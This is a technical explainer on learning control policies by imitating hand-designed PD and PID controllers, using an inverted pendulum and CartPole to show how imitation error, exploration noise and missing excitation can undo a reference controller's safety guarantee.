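# Learning a safe policy by imitating a hand-designed controller, and what imitation does to the safety guarantee

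## Reference controllers, safe regions and imitation

Reinforcement learning finds a control rule by trial and error. A program tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its rule to increase the total reward over a run. Early trials are poor because the program has not yet learned which actions earn reward. In a simulator, a poor trial uses a little computing time, but on a physical robot it can break the robot. *SafeExplorer* (2026) gives hardware damage and the cost of experiments as the reasons for its training method, in which a recovery controller intervenes to prevent falls.

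Many machines already have a control rule that runs them safely. An engineer wrote it, often as a formula with two or three constants, and it keeps the machine upright or on course, though not especially quickly or efficiently. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) note in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that control methods put stability and staying within limits first, often without optimising long-term reward, while reinforcement learning optimises reward and may reach dangerous states as it explores. An engineer who wants both safety and high reward can start the learning from the existing rule instead of from random behaviour.

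Most current reinforcement learning algorithms adjust the many weights of a neural network, and a formula with three constants gives them little to adjust. So the engineer first trains a network, the *clone*, to reproduce the outputs of the hand-designed formula, the *reference controller*, and then trains the clone further with reinforcement learning. Starting from an expert controller also avoids the slow first phase of training, according to Ke (2025) in *A Fast Initialization Method for Neural Network Controllers*. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from policies that they call "suboptimal yet conservative". Their policies come from recorded data or simulators, but the description fits most reference controllers.

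### From P to MPC

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the *state* of a system as a minimal set of variables that, together with the future inputs, determines everything the system does next. For a pole on a pivot, the state is the angle and the angular velocity. The angle alone is not enough, because a pole at 8° may be falling or coming back up. The *action* is the command sent to the motor, and a *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats "policy" and "feedback controller" as synonyms, so a reference controller is also a policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy often gives a probability distribution over actions, and the program draws an action from it.

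The simplest reference controllers work from the error e, the target value minus the measured value. Write e' for its rate of change and ∫e dt for its sum over time so far. The proportional (P), proportional-derivative (PD) and proportional-integral-derivative (PID) laws are then

P: u = kP·e

PD: u = kP·e + kD·e'

PID: u = kP·e + kI·∫e dt + kD·e'

where u is the action and the constants kP, kI and kD are the *gains*, which the engineer tunes. The proportional term pushes back in proportion to the present error. The derivative term resists motion and so damps oscillation, and the integral term builds up for as long as an error persists, until it has removed it.

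*Model predictive control* (MPC) uses a model of the system to find the best sequence of actions over a short future, subject to explicit limits on states and actions. It applies only the first action, then measures the state and solves the problem again at the next step. This repeated optimisation takes time, which gives engineers a different reason to clone the controller. Schoellig and colleagues point out that a network that approximates an MPC is often much faster to run, and that its running time is constant.

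### A pole to balance

The inverted pendulum makes a good running example because a reader can check every claim about it by hand. A mass sits at the top of a rigid rod, a motor turns the pivot, and θ is the angle from upright. Gammelli and colleagues derive its equation of motion, in which gravity contributes a term in sin θ. For small angles sin θ is nearly θ, and this replacement of a curve by a straight line is called *linearisation*. For a rod just under a metre long the result is

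θ'' = 10θ + u

where θ'' is the angular acceleration and u is the motor's torque divided by the pendulum's moment of inertia. With the motor off, the pole falls, and its deviation soon doubles every 0.22 seconds. The reference controller is the PD law

u = −20θ − 7θ'

The target is the upright position, so the error is −θ and the gains are 20 and 7. Putting this u into the equation of motion gives

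θ'' + 7θ' + 10θ = 0

Every solution for the deviation is a sum of two terms, one proportional to e^(−2t) and the other to e^(−5t), with t in seconds. The first term decays more slowly, so it mainly determines how long the pole takes to recover. A pole that starts at rest at 9° needs about 1.35 seconds to come within 1° of upright. This performance is safe but modest, as expected of a reference controller.

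Without the derivative term, the loop becomes θ'' = −10θ, and the pole swings between 9° and −9° forever with a period of about two seconds. Even with the derivative term, the PD law lets a steady push that adds 0.5 rad/s² of angular acceleration leave the pole leaning permanently at about 2.9°. An integral term with a small enough gain would remove the lean.

The designer must also decide which angles are acceptable. Here the *safe region* is |θ| ≤ 9°, which comes from Lim and colleagues' experiments on CartPole, a standard simulated benchmark in which the pole stands on a moving cart. The simulator ends a run when the pole passes 12° but does not define any state as unsafe, so they set the 9° limit themselves. They then trained a network to imitate a PID controller that balances the pole.

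### Why a safe region is not enough

Suppose the pole starts at rest somewhere inside 9°. With θ₀ for the starting angle, the solution is

θ(t) = θ₀ · (5e^(−2t) − 2e^(−5t)) / 3

which shrinks steadily towards zero and never changes sign. The pole stays inside.

If the pole starts at 8°, moving outward at 1 radian (57.3°) per second, it is also inside the safe region, and the PD law acts without error. The pole still passes 9° within about 0.02 seconds, peaks near 12.8° after 0.21 seconds, and spends more than half a second outside before it returns. Stopping within the remaining degree would require an average deceleration of about 1,640°/s², but the PD law begins with 481°/s².

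The safe region limits the angle but not the velocity, so it includes states from which this controller cannot keep the system inside the region. An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system, under a given controller, never leaves once it starts there. If an invariant set lies within the safe region, the system stays safe for all time from any starting state in that set. The designer chooses the safe region, but the invariant set also depends on the controller and the dynamics, and a stronger controller would have a larger one.

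Engineers usually find invariant sets with a *Lyapunov function*, a kind of generalised energy. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that never increases as the system runs. (If it strictly decreases away from the target, the system also converges there.) A state that starts with V below some level can never climb above that level, so each set of the form "V at most c" is invariant. For the pole, take

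V = 10θ² + θ'²

Under the PD law, the rate of change of V is −14θ'², which is never positive. With angles in degrees, the states with V ≤ 10 × 9² = 810 fill an ellipse that just touches 9° at zero velocity, and no trajectory leaves it. At 8° the ellipse admits outward speeds up to 13°/s, so it excludes the start at 57.3°/s. In the exact solution, the PD law can handle about 18°/s from 8° without crossing 9°, so this V guarantees safety for only part of that range.

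The reference controller guarantees that the pole never passes 9° provided it starts in the ellipse, the linear model is right, the sensors report angle and velocity exactly and without delay, the motor delivers the torque the formula specifies, and nobody pushes the pole. Linearisation introduces little error here, since sin θ and θ differ by about 0.4% at 9°, but Gammelli and colleagues warn that far from the point of linearisation a controller designed this way may destabilise the system. On a real pole, a weak motor or a slow sensor would be more likely to cause a failure. Every controller's guarantee depends on a starting set and a list of conditions like these, which "the PD controller is safe" leaves unstated.

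### For every run, for most runs, or on average

Every trajectory that starts in the ellipse is guaranteed to stay in it. Engineers can extend this guarantee to a disturbed system if they assume a limit on the disturbance and prove that the ellipse stays invariant for every disturbance within that limit. This approach does not work for Gaussian noise, which much of learning theory assumes. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a sufficiently unlucky run can leave any bounded region whatever the controller does.

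A guarantee *with stated probability* allows for this. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

P(the state is in the safe set at every step of the run) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the risk that the designer accepts. The words "at every step" matter a good deal. A 1% risk at each step, if the steps were independent, would make a violation in a run of 500 steps more than 99% likely. Such a guarantee is also laborious to confirm by testing: to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs contain a violation, an engineer needs about 300 independent runs with none.

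The most common guarantee in reinforcement learning is weaker and holds *in expectation*. The designer assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour, say 1 for each step outside the safe region, and requires the average total cost per run to stay below a budget. Schoellig and colleagues describe this as trading strict invariance for average performance. If the budget is one unsafe step per run, a policy that leaves the safe region for one step in every run meets it, and so does a policy that stays inside for 99 runs and spends 100 steps outside in the hundredth. Both have the same expected cost, but the probability that a run contains an unsafe step is 100% for the first policy and 1% for the second. Mestres and colleagues note that the probabilistic and expected-cost formulations are not equivalent, although a suitable cost can make the expected-cost constraint imply the probabilistic one. With the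 cost used here, a budget of δ unsafe steps per run is enough, because at most a fraction δ of runs can then contain any unsafe step.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic mismatch between safe controller design and reinforcement learning. Safe controller design seeks the largest set of states from which a system can stay safe indefinitely, while reinforcement learning maximises expected return over a user-chosen distribution of starting states. A policy can therefore score well and still fail from rare starting states where a better policy would have stayed safe.

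Papers sometimes combine two of these guarantees in a way that is easy to misread. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, that expected cost stays within a limit. The probability is over the randomness of the learning process, and the theorem does not bound the cost of any single run. The guarantee of Wendl and colleagues, that their method is safe throughout learning, has the same structure. It also assumes Gaussian noise, known limits on how sharply the dynamics can vary, and a starting policy that is already safe. The PD law on the linear pole has a stronger guarantee than either of these within its ellipse. In the comparison by Schoellig and colleagues, model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the system, has no intrinsic guarantee.

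### Behaviour cloning

The usual way to make the clone is *behaviour cloning*, which is regression of actions on states. The engineer runs the reference controller and records pairs of a state sᵢ and the action uᵢ that the controller took there. A network π with adjustable weights then predicts an action for each recorded state, and an optimiser changes the weights to reduce the mean squared error over the N pairs:

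L = (1/N) · Σ |π(sᵢ) − uᵢ|²

Imitation learning uses no reward. Gammelli and colleagues list other possible loss functions and note that the expert can be a human operator or an existing control policy. A formula is a more convenient expert than a human because it can give the right action for any state, as many times as needed, with very little computation.

*Human-Robot Navigation using Event-based Cameras and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains a typical case.

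The researchers first built a PD-based controller that set a wheeled robot's speeds from a pedestrian's position in the camera image. They kept a few successful trajectories and used them to train a small network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 30 neurons, minimizing mean squared error. They did this to speed up the later reinforcement learning.

The pole's PD law is linear in angle and velocity, so cloning it with a linear fit recovers the gains 20 and 7 exactly from any two states that are not multiples of each other. A general neural network is not restricted to linear functions and will match the law only approximately. The *imitation error* is the difference between the network's action and the reference controller's action in the same state. The loss L is the average squared imitation error over the recorded states, but the PD law's guarantee covers every trajectory that starts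 in the ellipse. Errors that are small on average can therefore still break the guarantee.

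## How a PID controller becomes a policy that can explore

The PD law gives one action for each state. With the pole at rest at 5°, it always commands −100°/s², so a recording of the controller contains no evidence on whether −80°/s² or −120°/s² would earn more reward there. Reinforcement learning needs such comparisons. The engineer therefore adds randomness to the clone's output, lets the randomised clone run the machine, and trains a better policy on the data it collects. Lim and colleagues follow this sequence with a PID controller on CartPole, in a method they call Safe-Support Q-Learning.

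### Recording the controller and fitting the network

Each run of the controller produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives pseudocode for the standard procedure. The program first pools the state-action pairs from all the trajectories. It then draws small batches from the pool and adjusts the network's weights after each batch to reduce the loss.

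Flattening discards the order of the pairs. The order doesn't matter for a PD law, but the integral term of a PID law depends on past errors, so two pairs with the same angle and velocity can have different actions. A network that receives only the angle and velocity will average those actions. To copy the integral term, the engineer has to give the network the accumulated error as well. Lim and colleagues do not say whether their network had this input.

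Simple systems don't need many recordings. In *IF-CPS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer networks on 100 expert demonstrations for each of six tasks, including CartPole, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) and a chemical reactor. They wanted to trace a clone's failures back to particular demonstrations, so they planted faulty ones. With 20% of the demonstrations faulty, the cloned quadrotor controller quickly diverged from its course, and the cloned reactor controller overshot towards its 400 K safety limit. A formula is more consistent than a human demonstrator, but a faulty sensor or a logging error can still spoil its recordings.

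Motors have limits, so many policy networks end in a tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a way to fit such a network. The program clips each recorded action to just inside −1 and 1, applies the inverse of tanh, and trains the network to predict the result. The clipping is needed because the inverse is infinite at exactly −1 and 1, and a recorded action sits at one of those limits whenever the PID controller's formula gives a value beyond what the motor can deliver.

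The same method adds noisy copies of each recorded state to train the network on a wider range of inputs, and pairs every copy with the original action. The copies do not teach the network how to recover from a deviation, because the action is not recomputed for the new state. For example, the recorded action for the pole at rest at 3° is −60°/s². A noisy copy at 4° would be paired with the same −60°/s², although the PD law commands −80°/s² there. A network fitted to many such copies tends to learn gains that are too low. An engineer who has the formula can compute the right action for each copy instead.

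### Adding randomness

The policy that acts while the program collects data is the *behaviour policy*. Lim and colleagues want theirs to be safe and varied, and do not need it to earn much reward. When the action is a continuous quantity such as a force, they use one of two forms of randomness. The first adds noise of a fixed size to the network's output μ(s):

a = clip(μ(s) + w, a_min, a_max), where w ~ N(0, σ²)

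Here N(0, σ²) is a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and "clip" cuts the result off at the smallest and largest valid actions. In the other form, the network outputs both a mean and a standard deviation for each state:

z ~ N(μ(s), σ(s)²), a = tanh(z)

With the fixed σ, the behaviour policy is as random at 8.9° as at 0°. A state-dependent σ(s) could be small near the edge of the safe region and larger in the middle, but the network will not learn this from a recording of a PD law, because the law always takes the same action in a given state. A σ(s) fitted to such a recording by maximum likelihood mostly reflects the network's fitting error in each region. Someone has to add useful variation deliberately. Lim and colleagues say that they introduced randomness "for balanced exploration" but do not describe how they set it.

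In the version of CartPole with only two actions, left and right, the policy explores with an ε-greedy rule. It usually takes its preferred action, but with a small probability ε it picks at random from the safe actions.

The clip and the tanh keep the action within the motor's range, but they do not keep the pole within 9°. Suppose a network copies the PD law perfectly and the program adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 rad/s², drawn afresh 50 times a second. The PD law commands only 3.1 rad/s² for a pole at rest at 9°. If the motor is strong enough for clipping to be rare, the angle varies around upright with a standard deviation of about 3.4°, and the pole spends about 0.9% of its time outside the safe region. Halving the noise halves the standard deviation of the angle and reduces the time outside to less than one part in a million. So the size of the noise can matter as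 much as the accuracy of the clone. The noise would have the same effect if the engineer added it directly to the PID formula, without training a clone.

### An imitated controller or a safe dataset

Lim and colleagues build the behaviour policy in one of two ways. In the hand-crafted approach, the designer starts from rules or a controller. For FrozenLake, a benchmark in which an agent crosses a 4×4 grid with holes in it, they gave zero probability to moves that lead into a hole. Writing such rules for every state becomes impractical in larger problems, so for those they design a controller and train a network to imitate it. The network, with added randomness, then acts in the environment and supplies new data as learning proceeds.

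The dataset route starts from stored transitions, none of which visits an unsafe state. The program fits a network to them by maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions, which for Gaussian noise of fixed size is the same as minimising the mean squared error. All the learning is *offline*, meaning that it uses only the stored data. The fitted network is used to keep the final policy close to the actions in the dataset, and never controls the system itself. Lim and colleagues explain that a policy fitted this way does not strictly guarantee safety when it runs, because it may lead to states outside the dataset.

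This reason also applies to the hand-crafted route. On CartPole, the PID controller also collected the safe dataset, so in both routes a network learns to copy the same PID controller from examples. In the hand-crafted route, Lim and colleagues let the copy choose the actions.

If the copy never drives, the final policy can learn only from what the dataset contains. *Expert-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Sample-Efficient Control of Dynamical Systems* (Manna, Naha and Adib Yaghmaie, 2025) notes that learning offline from an expert avoids unsafe exploration but depends on the quality and coverage of the data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) describes the same limit for methods that learn a safe set from stored demonstrations.

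### Learning from the data

Q-learning estimates a function Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. This total weights a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. For each recorded step from s to a next state s' with reward r, the program moves Q(s, a) towards a *Bellman target*, which is r plus γ times the value of s'. In ordinary Q-learning, the value of s' is the largest Q(s', a') over all actions a'.

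Taking the largest value causes trouble when the data contain no unsafe states. The network has never seen an action end badly, so it may give a high value to an action that nobody has tried, and the maximum will then select that action. Lim and colleagues discourage this by charging a price for departing from the behaviour policy π_b. Their target is

y = r + γ · max over π of [ Σ π(a|s')·Q(s', a) − λ·KL(π ‖ π_b) ]

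where the sum runs over the actions, π(a|s') is the probability that π takes action a in state s', and λ sets the price. (At the end of an episode the target is just r.) The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when π equals π_b and becomes large when π often takes an action that π_b almost never takes. The maximum has an exact solution:

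y = r + γλ · ln Σ π_b(a|s')·exp(Q(s', a)/λ)

The policy that achieves it is

π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s)·exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

so the learned policy takes the behaviour policy's probabilities and raises those of the actions with high Q. For finite sets of states and actions, Lim and colleagues prove that exactly one Q-function is consistent with these targets.

Suppose the behaviour policy goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, and the Q-values are 10 for left and 12 for right. Ordinary Q-learning assigns this state a value of 12, while the average under the behaviour policy is 10.2. With λ = 1, the formula gives 10.49, and the learned policy goes right 45% of the time. With λ = 10, the value falls to 10.22 and the policy goes right 12% of the time, close to the behaviour policy. With λ = 0.1, the value is 11.77 and the policy nearly always goes right.

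The KL divergence is infinite if π takes an action to which π_b gives zero probability. To avoid this, Lim and colleagues mix a small share of uniformly random choice into π_b when they compute the target, but still collect data with the original π_b. The learned policy then gives every action some probability, including actions the designer had ruled out, so the KL penalty does not by itself ensure safety.

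With continuous forces the sum becomes an integral, which the program estimates from a sample of the behaviour policy's actions. After training Q, it freezes Q and trains a separate network μ_new to approximate the formula for π. When the behaviour policy has fixed noise σ, the loss for a state s and a random perturbation w is

|μ_new(s) + w − μ(s)|² / (2σ²) − Q(s, μ_new(s) + w) / λ

The first term penalises distance from the clone, and the second favours actions with high Q. The program draws the states for this step from a Gaussian centred on zero instead of from the recorded runs. In CartPole, the pole is upright and the cart is centred at zero, so a narrow Gaussian would stay close to states that the controller has visited, while a wide one would include states that no safe run reached, where neither the clone nor Q has any training data.

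The behaviour policy stays fixed throughout. In online training it alone collects the data, so the safety of data collection depends on the clone and its noise, not on the KL penalty, which affects only the final policy.

### The CartPole results

Lim and colleagues tested both routes on CartPole, once with two actions, left and right, and once with a continuous force between −1 and 1. The agent earned 1 point per step. The limits were again 9° for safety and 12° for ending the episode, which also ended when the cart left its track or after 500 steps. They averaged results over five random seeds and compared six baselines, all trained with the same behaviour policy. The baselines were DQN, the standard deep Q-learning method, and five methods developed for learning from stored data (CQL, BCQ, IQL, TD3+BC and BEAR). TD3+BC and BEAR apply only to continuous actions.

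With two actions, Safe-Support Q-Learning consistently reached optimal performance by either route, while most baselines were unstable or failed to learn an effective policy. With a continuous force and the imitated PID controller, it learned smoothly, and BCQ and TD3+BC reached similar returns. In both settings, its Q-values closely matched the rewards the policy later collected, while the baselines' Q-values were often far too high or too low.

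The method performed poorly when it used a continuous force with the dataset route. Its returns were low, its Q-values no longer matched the actual rewards, and its policy was overly conservative. Lim and colleagues attribute this to imperfect estimation of the behaviour policy. Some baselines gained by extrapolating beyond the data, which this method avoids by design. The variety of the data probably matters too, because a recording of a PID controller can easily include both left and right pushes from similar states but covers a continuous range of forces much more thinly.

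To compare safety, the researchers took a policy every 100 episodes of training and grouped these policies by return. They then measured the largest pole angle, the average amount by which the angle exceeded 7°, and the share of episodes in which it ever passed 9°. Their method had a lower share of unsafe episodes than the baselines over most of the range, and almost always the lowest near a return of 500. Grouping by return makes the comparison fairer because a CartPole policy that drops the pole early gets a low return. A policy can still behave unsafely with a return of 500, since the pole can swing between 9° and 12° without ending the episode.

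### What the safety claim assumes

Lim and colleagues adopt the strict requirement that "the learning process must not produce trajectories that visit unsafe states." They meet it by assuming that the behaviour policy stays in the safe set. They call this assumption "primarily conceptual" and say that ensuring it may be trivial in some environments and challenging in others. They note that in practice their formulation allows a small probability of visiting unsafe states.

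FrozenLake is one of the easy cases because a designer can check every combination of its 16 states and four moves by hand. The Q-values for the unsafe moves stayed at zero after training, as they should if no run ever took those moves.

CartPole is harder, and Lim and colleagues offer no comparable check there. They report unsafe-episode rates for the learned policies and the baselines, but not for the clone that collected the data or the PID controller it copied. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can produce a relatively safe policy, but it does not establish the paper's main claim, that training was free of unsafe states.

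The missing test would be easy to run in a simulator. An engineer could run the PID controller, the clone without noise and the clone with noise from the same starting states, and count the runs in which the pole passes 9°. If the noiseless clone failed more often than the controller, imitation error would be the cause, and any further increase with noise would be due to exploration.

### PD controllers as demonstrators elsewhere

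Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded TD3-PID Hybrid Controller for Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking in Wind Disturbance Environments*, used a hand-tuned controller to start training a quadrotor's horizontal position control. They call it a PID expert, but they set its integral gain to zero, so it is a PD controller. Its proportional gain is 2.0 and its derivative gain is 0.5. They recorded it in simulation and trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons to mimic it.

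Zhang and colleagues' method explores differently from that of Lim and colleagues. At each step, the program chooses between the fixed clone and a second policy, which is being trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm TD3 and acts with added noise. The clone takes every step at first, then the probability of choosing the TD3 policy rises until that policy has full control. The training loss also penalizes differing from the clone, but this penalty fades and disappears after 75,000 steps. (Manna and colleagues also keep a cloning term in the objective during online learning.) Zhang and colleagues say that relying on the clone at first ensures safe exploration. Their evidence is that early rewards were higher with the expert's guidance than without it. They report rewards and tracking errors, but not the number of state-action pairs they recorded or a count of violations by the clone.

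The person-following robot in *Human-Robot Navigation using Event-based Cameras and Reinforcement Learning* provides a rare comparison between a PD controller and its clone. The robot has to stay about 2 m behind a walking person, and a training episode ends if the distance falls below 1 m or exceeds 3 m. The researchers do not say how many trajectories "a few" was. In simulation, the three controllers kept these distances:

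| Controller | Mean distance | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD controller | 2.59 m | 1.96 m | 3.15 m |
| Clone | 2.08 m | 1.67 m | 2.60 m |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.08 m | 1.68 m | 2.75 m |

The PD controller went past the 3 m limit and the clone did not. The researchers did not count violations over repeated runs, so this is weak evidence of how often either would fail. But the clone followed half a metre closer on average, so it did not closely copy the controller. Training only on successful trajectories may explain this, since it would have removed the controller's worst behaviour from the data. The difference favoured the clone here, but it also means that a safety argument about the PD controller would not have applied to the clone.

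A PD controller can also carry out a cloned policy's actions instead of providing the demonstrations. In *Tune to Learn* (2026), the policy outputs target positions and a PD controller moves the robot towards them. Behaviour cloning worked best there with compliant, overdamped gains, which make the robot yield to contact and settle without oscillating.

A policy that starts as a clone can still have accidents if it soon takes over the driving during training. In *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*, Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate professional racing drivers in a simulator, then improved this clone with reinforcement learning. Early in the reinforcement learning phase, the cars had trouble completing a lap and often spun or left the track. They began to finish laps more consistently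 after about 5 million steps.

In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) found that a network trained by plain imitation broke the constraints in 15% of episodes on an autonomous racing task. They then followed each imitation step in training with several steps that pulled the network's actions towards the safe set. This reduced the figure to 1% without increasing lap times or using a safety filter at run time. Their analysis shows that, under certain conditions, the violations vanish in the limit on the states in the training data, but it does not cover other states the car may reach.

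## How imitation error takes a policy out of the safe region

A clone's imitation error acts on the pole exactly as an outside push would. Let e be the clone's action minus the PD law's action in the same state. The equation of motion is then

θ'' + 7θ' + 10θ = e

The left side describes the stable loop under the PD law, and the right side is the clone's error. Whether the pole leaves the safe region depends on how large e becomes and whether e grows with the deviation it causes.

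### How much error the PD law can absorb

Suppose the size of e never exceeds ε. For a pole released at rest at an angle θ₀, the worst possible angle at time t satisfies

|θ(t)| ≤ g(t)·θ₀ + (1 − g(t))·ε/10

Here g(t) is the fraction of the starting angle that remains at time t without error. It falls from 1 to 0, so the right side is a weighted average of the starting angle and ε/10, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. Since 9° is 0.157 rad, a pole released at rest inside 9° stays inside for every error up to 1.57 rad/s², however the error varies over time. A larger constant error pushes the pole out; for example, an error of 2 rad/s² takes an upright pole past 9° in about one second.

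The allowed error of 1.57 rad/s² is large, at half of the 3.14 rad/s² that the PD law commands for a pole at rest at 9°. But outside disturbances count toward the same limit, so a steady push of 0.5 rad/s² leaves only 1.07 rad/s² for the clone's errors.

The limit of 1.57 has to be a *uniform error bound*, meaning that it holds at every state the pole might reach, which here includes all angles up to 9° and speeds up to about 30°/s. Without such a bound, the reasoning can seem circular. *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) describes this problem for linear systems in general, where the deviation and the controller's error each stay small only if the other does. A uniform bound resolves it because the error is within the limit everywhere in the set, which prevents the pole from leaving. A bound on the average error over the training data does not guarantee this.

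The allowable imitation error depends on the controller. Without the derivative term, the loop is θ'' + 10θ = e. With no error, the pole swings forever but never passes its starting angle. An error of 0.1 rad/s² that alternates at the frequency of the swing makes each swing larger, so a pole that starts upright reaches 9° in about 10 seconds. Under the PD law, the same error moves the pole by about a quarter of a degree.

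Resonance might look like an unlucky coincidence, but a clone produces it without any help. Its error depends on the state, and the state is swinging at the resonant frequency. If a clone of the proportional law responded to velocity with a gain of 0.2 in the wrong direction, the swing would double every 7 seconds. (Lyapunov functions can supply similar tolerances for controllers whose equations nobody can solve by hand.)

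### A clone with no training error that drops the pole

A second or so after release under the PD law, the fast part of the pole's motion, e^(−5t), has nearly vanished. Only the slow part, e^(−2t), remains, so the velocity is −2 times the angle. Suppose an engineer trims off the start of each recording and keeps only this settled motion. In every recorded state θ' = −2θ, so the PD law's action is

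−20θ − 7·(−2θ) = −6θ

The clone u = −6θ matches every recorded action exactly. Its training loss is zero, and its loss on fresh recordings of the same kind is also zero. But with this clone in control, the pole obeys

θ'' = 10θ − 6θ = 4θ

whose solutions combine e^(−2t) with e^(2t). From a state with θ' = −2θ exactly, the clone reproduces the PD law's run perfectly. Any disturbance adds some of the growing part. If a draught changes the velocity by 0.1°/s, the pole passes 9° about 3 seconds later.

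The earlier tolerance of 1.57 rad/s² still applies, but the clone's imitation error exceeds it. The error is 7(θ' + 2θ), which is zero in the recorded states and grows in proportion to the distance from them. Once the growing part of the pole's motion dominates, the error passes this tolerance when the pole is at about 3.2°.

Any linear clone u = −aθ − bθ' with a = 6 + 2b fits these recordings exactly, and −6θ is just the case b = 0. The motion under such a clone combines e^(−2t) with e^((2−b)t). The recordings determine the first term but not b, so they leave the second unconstrained. The PD law has b = 7, but every clone with b below 2 is unstable. Gradient descent on the two gains, started from zero with unscaled inputs, converges to one of these unstable clones, with a = 1.2 and b = −2.4. Its velocity term pushes the pole in the direction it is already moving, and the deviation grows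 as e^(4.4t).

The recorded states are all multiples of one another, so they cannot determine both gains. Two states that are not multiples of each other would be enough, as they were when a linear fit recovered the PD law exactly. Recordings that begin from rest contain only a few such states. One second after release, the fast part is about 2% of the slow part, and a small sensor error can hide it. Control engineers say that recordings like these lack *excitation*. A good controller produces them because it removes deviations quickly.

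More recordings of settled motion would not help. *Dissipative Imitation Learning for Discrete Dynamic Output Feedback Control* (2023) argues more generally that imitation without added constraints does not guarantee stability, and that using larger datasets is a resource-intensive heuristic that does not guarantee it either.

### Other routes out

A clone may lack an input that the controller uses. If the network receives the angle but not the velocity, it cannot learn to damp the pole, however long it trains. A torque that depends only on the angle removes energy as the pole swings away from upright and returns the same energy as the pole swings back. At best, the pole swings forever, as it does under the proportional law, with no tolerance for an error at the resonant frequency. If a clone of a PID law lacks only the accumulated error, it has the milder problem that it cannot remove a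 steady lean.

Motor limits also reduce how much imitation error a policy can make and stay safe. Suppose the motor can deliver at most 2 rad/s². At 9°, gravity pulls the pole outward with 1.57 rad/s², so only 0.43 rad/s² is left to bring it back. The recorded action there is −2, and a clone that outputs −1.5 lets the pole fall because gravity's pull is stronger. With a stronger motor, the same imitation error of 0.5 would have been harmless.

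Exploration noise uses up the allowance in the same way as imitation error.

Most of the literature discusses policies that leave the safe region after reaching states absent from the demonstrations. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how a small error moves the robot to a state the expert rarely visited, where the policy has to act on unfamiliar input and its next error is likely to be larger. The difference between the demonstrated states and the states the policy reaches is called *covariate shift*, and the growth of the deviation is called *compounding error*. In *Safety Meets Speed*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about networks that approximate model predictive control. These networks typically lose the optimiser's explicit guarantees on constraints, and as models become more complex, the training data often fail to cover the states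 met in use.

Robot experiments suggest that compounding is common in practice. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Policies that chose every action from the current observation succeeded 68.9% of the time. Policies that predicted a sequence of actions and carried out several before the next observation (*action chunking*) succeeded 89.2% of the time. On several tasks, the two kinds of policy differed greatly in success even though they predicted held-out human actions about equally well. Part of the overall gap arises because people, unlike a PD law, pause and react late in ways that a policy without memory cannot copy.

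### Counting mistakes when actions are discrete

The best-known bound on compounding comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let a run last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and suppose the clone picks a different action from the teacher with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits. The clone's expected total cost then exceeds the teacher's by at most

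T²ε

Until its first mistake, the clone visits the same states as the teacher would, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most ε, and the chance of a mistake during the run is at most Tε. Nothing is known about the clone's behaviour after a mistake, so the bound assumes the full cost at every remaining step, which totals at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T²ε. With T = 500 and ε = 0.0001, this is 25, out of a maximum possible cost of 500.

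Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a problem that does show this quadratic growth. A program predicts a sequence, and each prediction becomes the next input. One slip makes every later output wrong until another slip reverses it. With the same T and ε, their formula gives about 12 expected mistakes, while the program would be expected to make 0.05 if it always received the correct previous output. The paper's remedy is DAgger, in which the teacher labels states that the learner reaches.

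The first step of this argument is the useful part for safety. If the teacher and the clone start from the same state and experience the same disturbances, their runs are identical until the first time step at which their actions differ. This comparison, called a *coupling*, shows that the clone leaves the teacher's trajectory with probability at most Tε, or 5% in the example. If the teacher passes 9° in 1% of runs, the clone therefore does so in at most 6%.

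Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, state the general version. The clone's loss of reward is at most the number of steps, T, times the *total variation distance* between the two distributions of trajectories, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. "The pole passes 9° at some point" is one such event, so its added risk is at most the total variation distance, without the factor T.

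In the two-action version of CartPole, an engineer could check this bound without letting the clone control the cart. The engineer records 59 new runs of the PID controller and computes the clone's action in every recorded state. If the clone's action always matches the controller's, the engineer can be 95% confident that the two would differ at least once in fewer than 5% of the controller's runs, and therefore that the clone would depart from the controller in fewer than 5% of its own runs. The bound is cautious because one wrong push rarely topples the pole.

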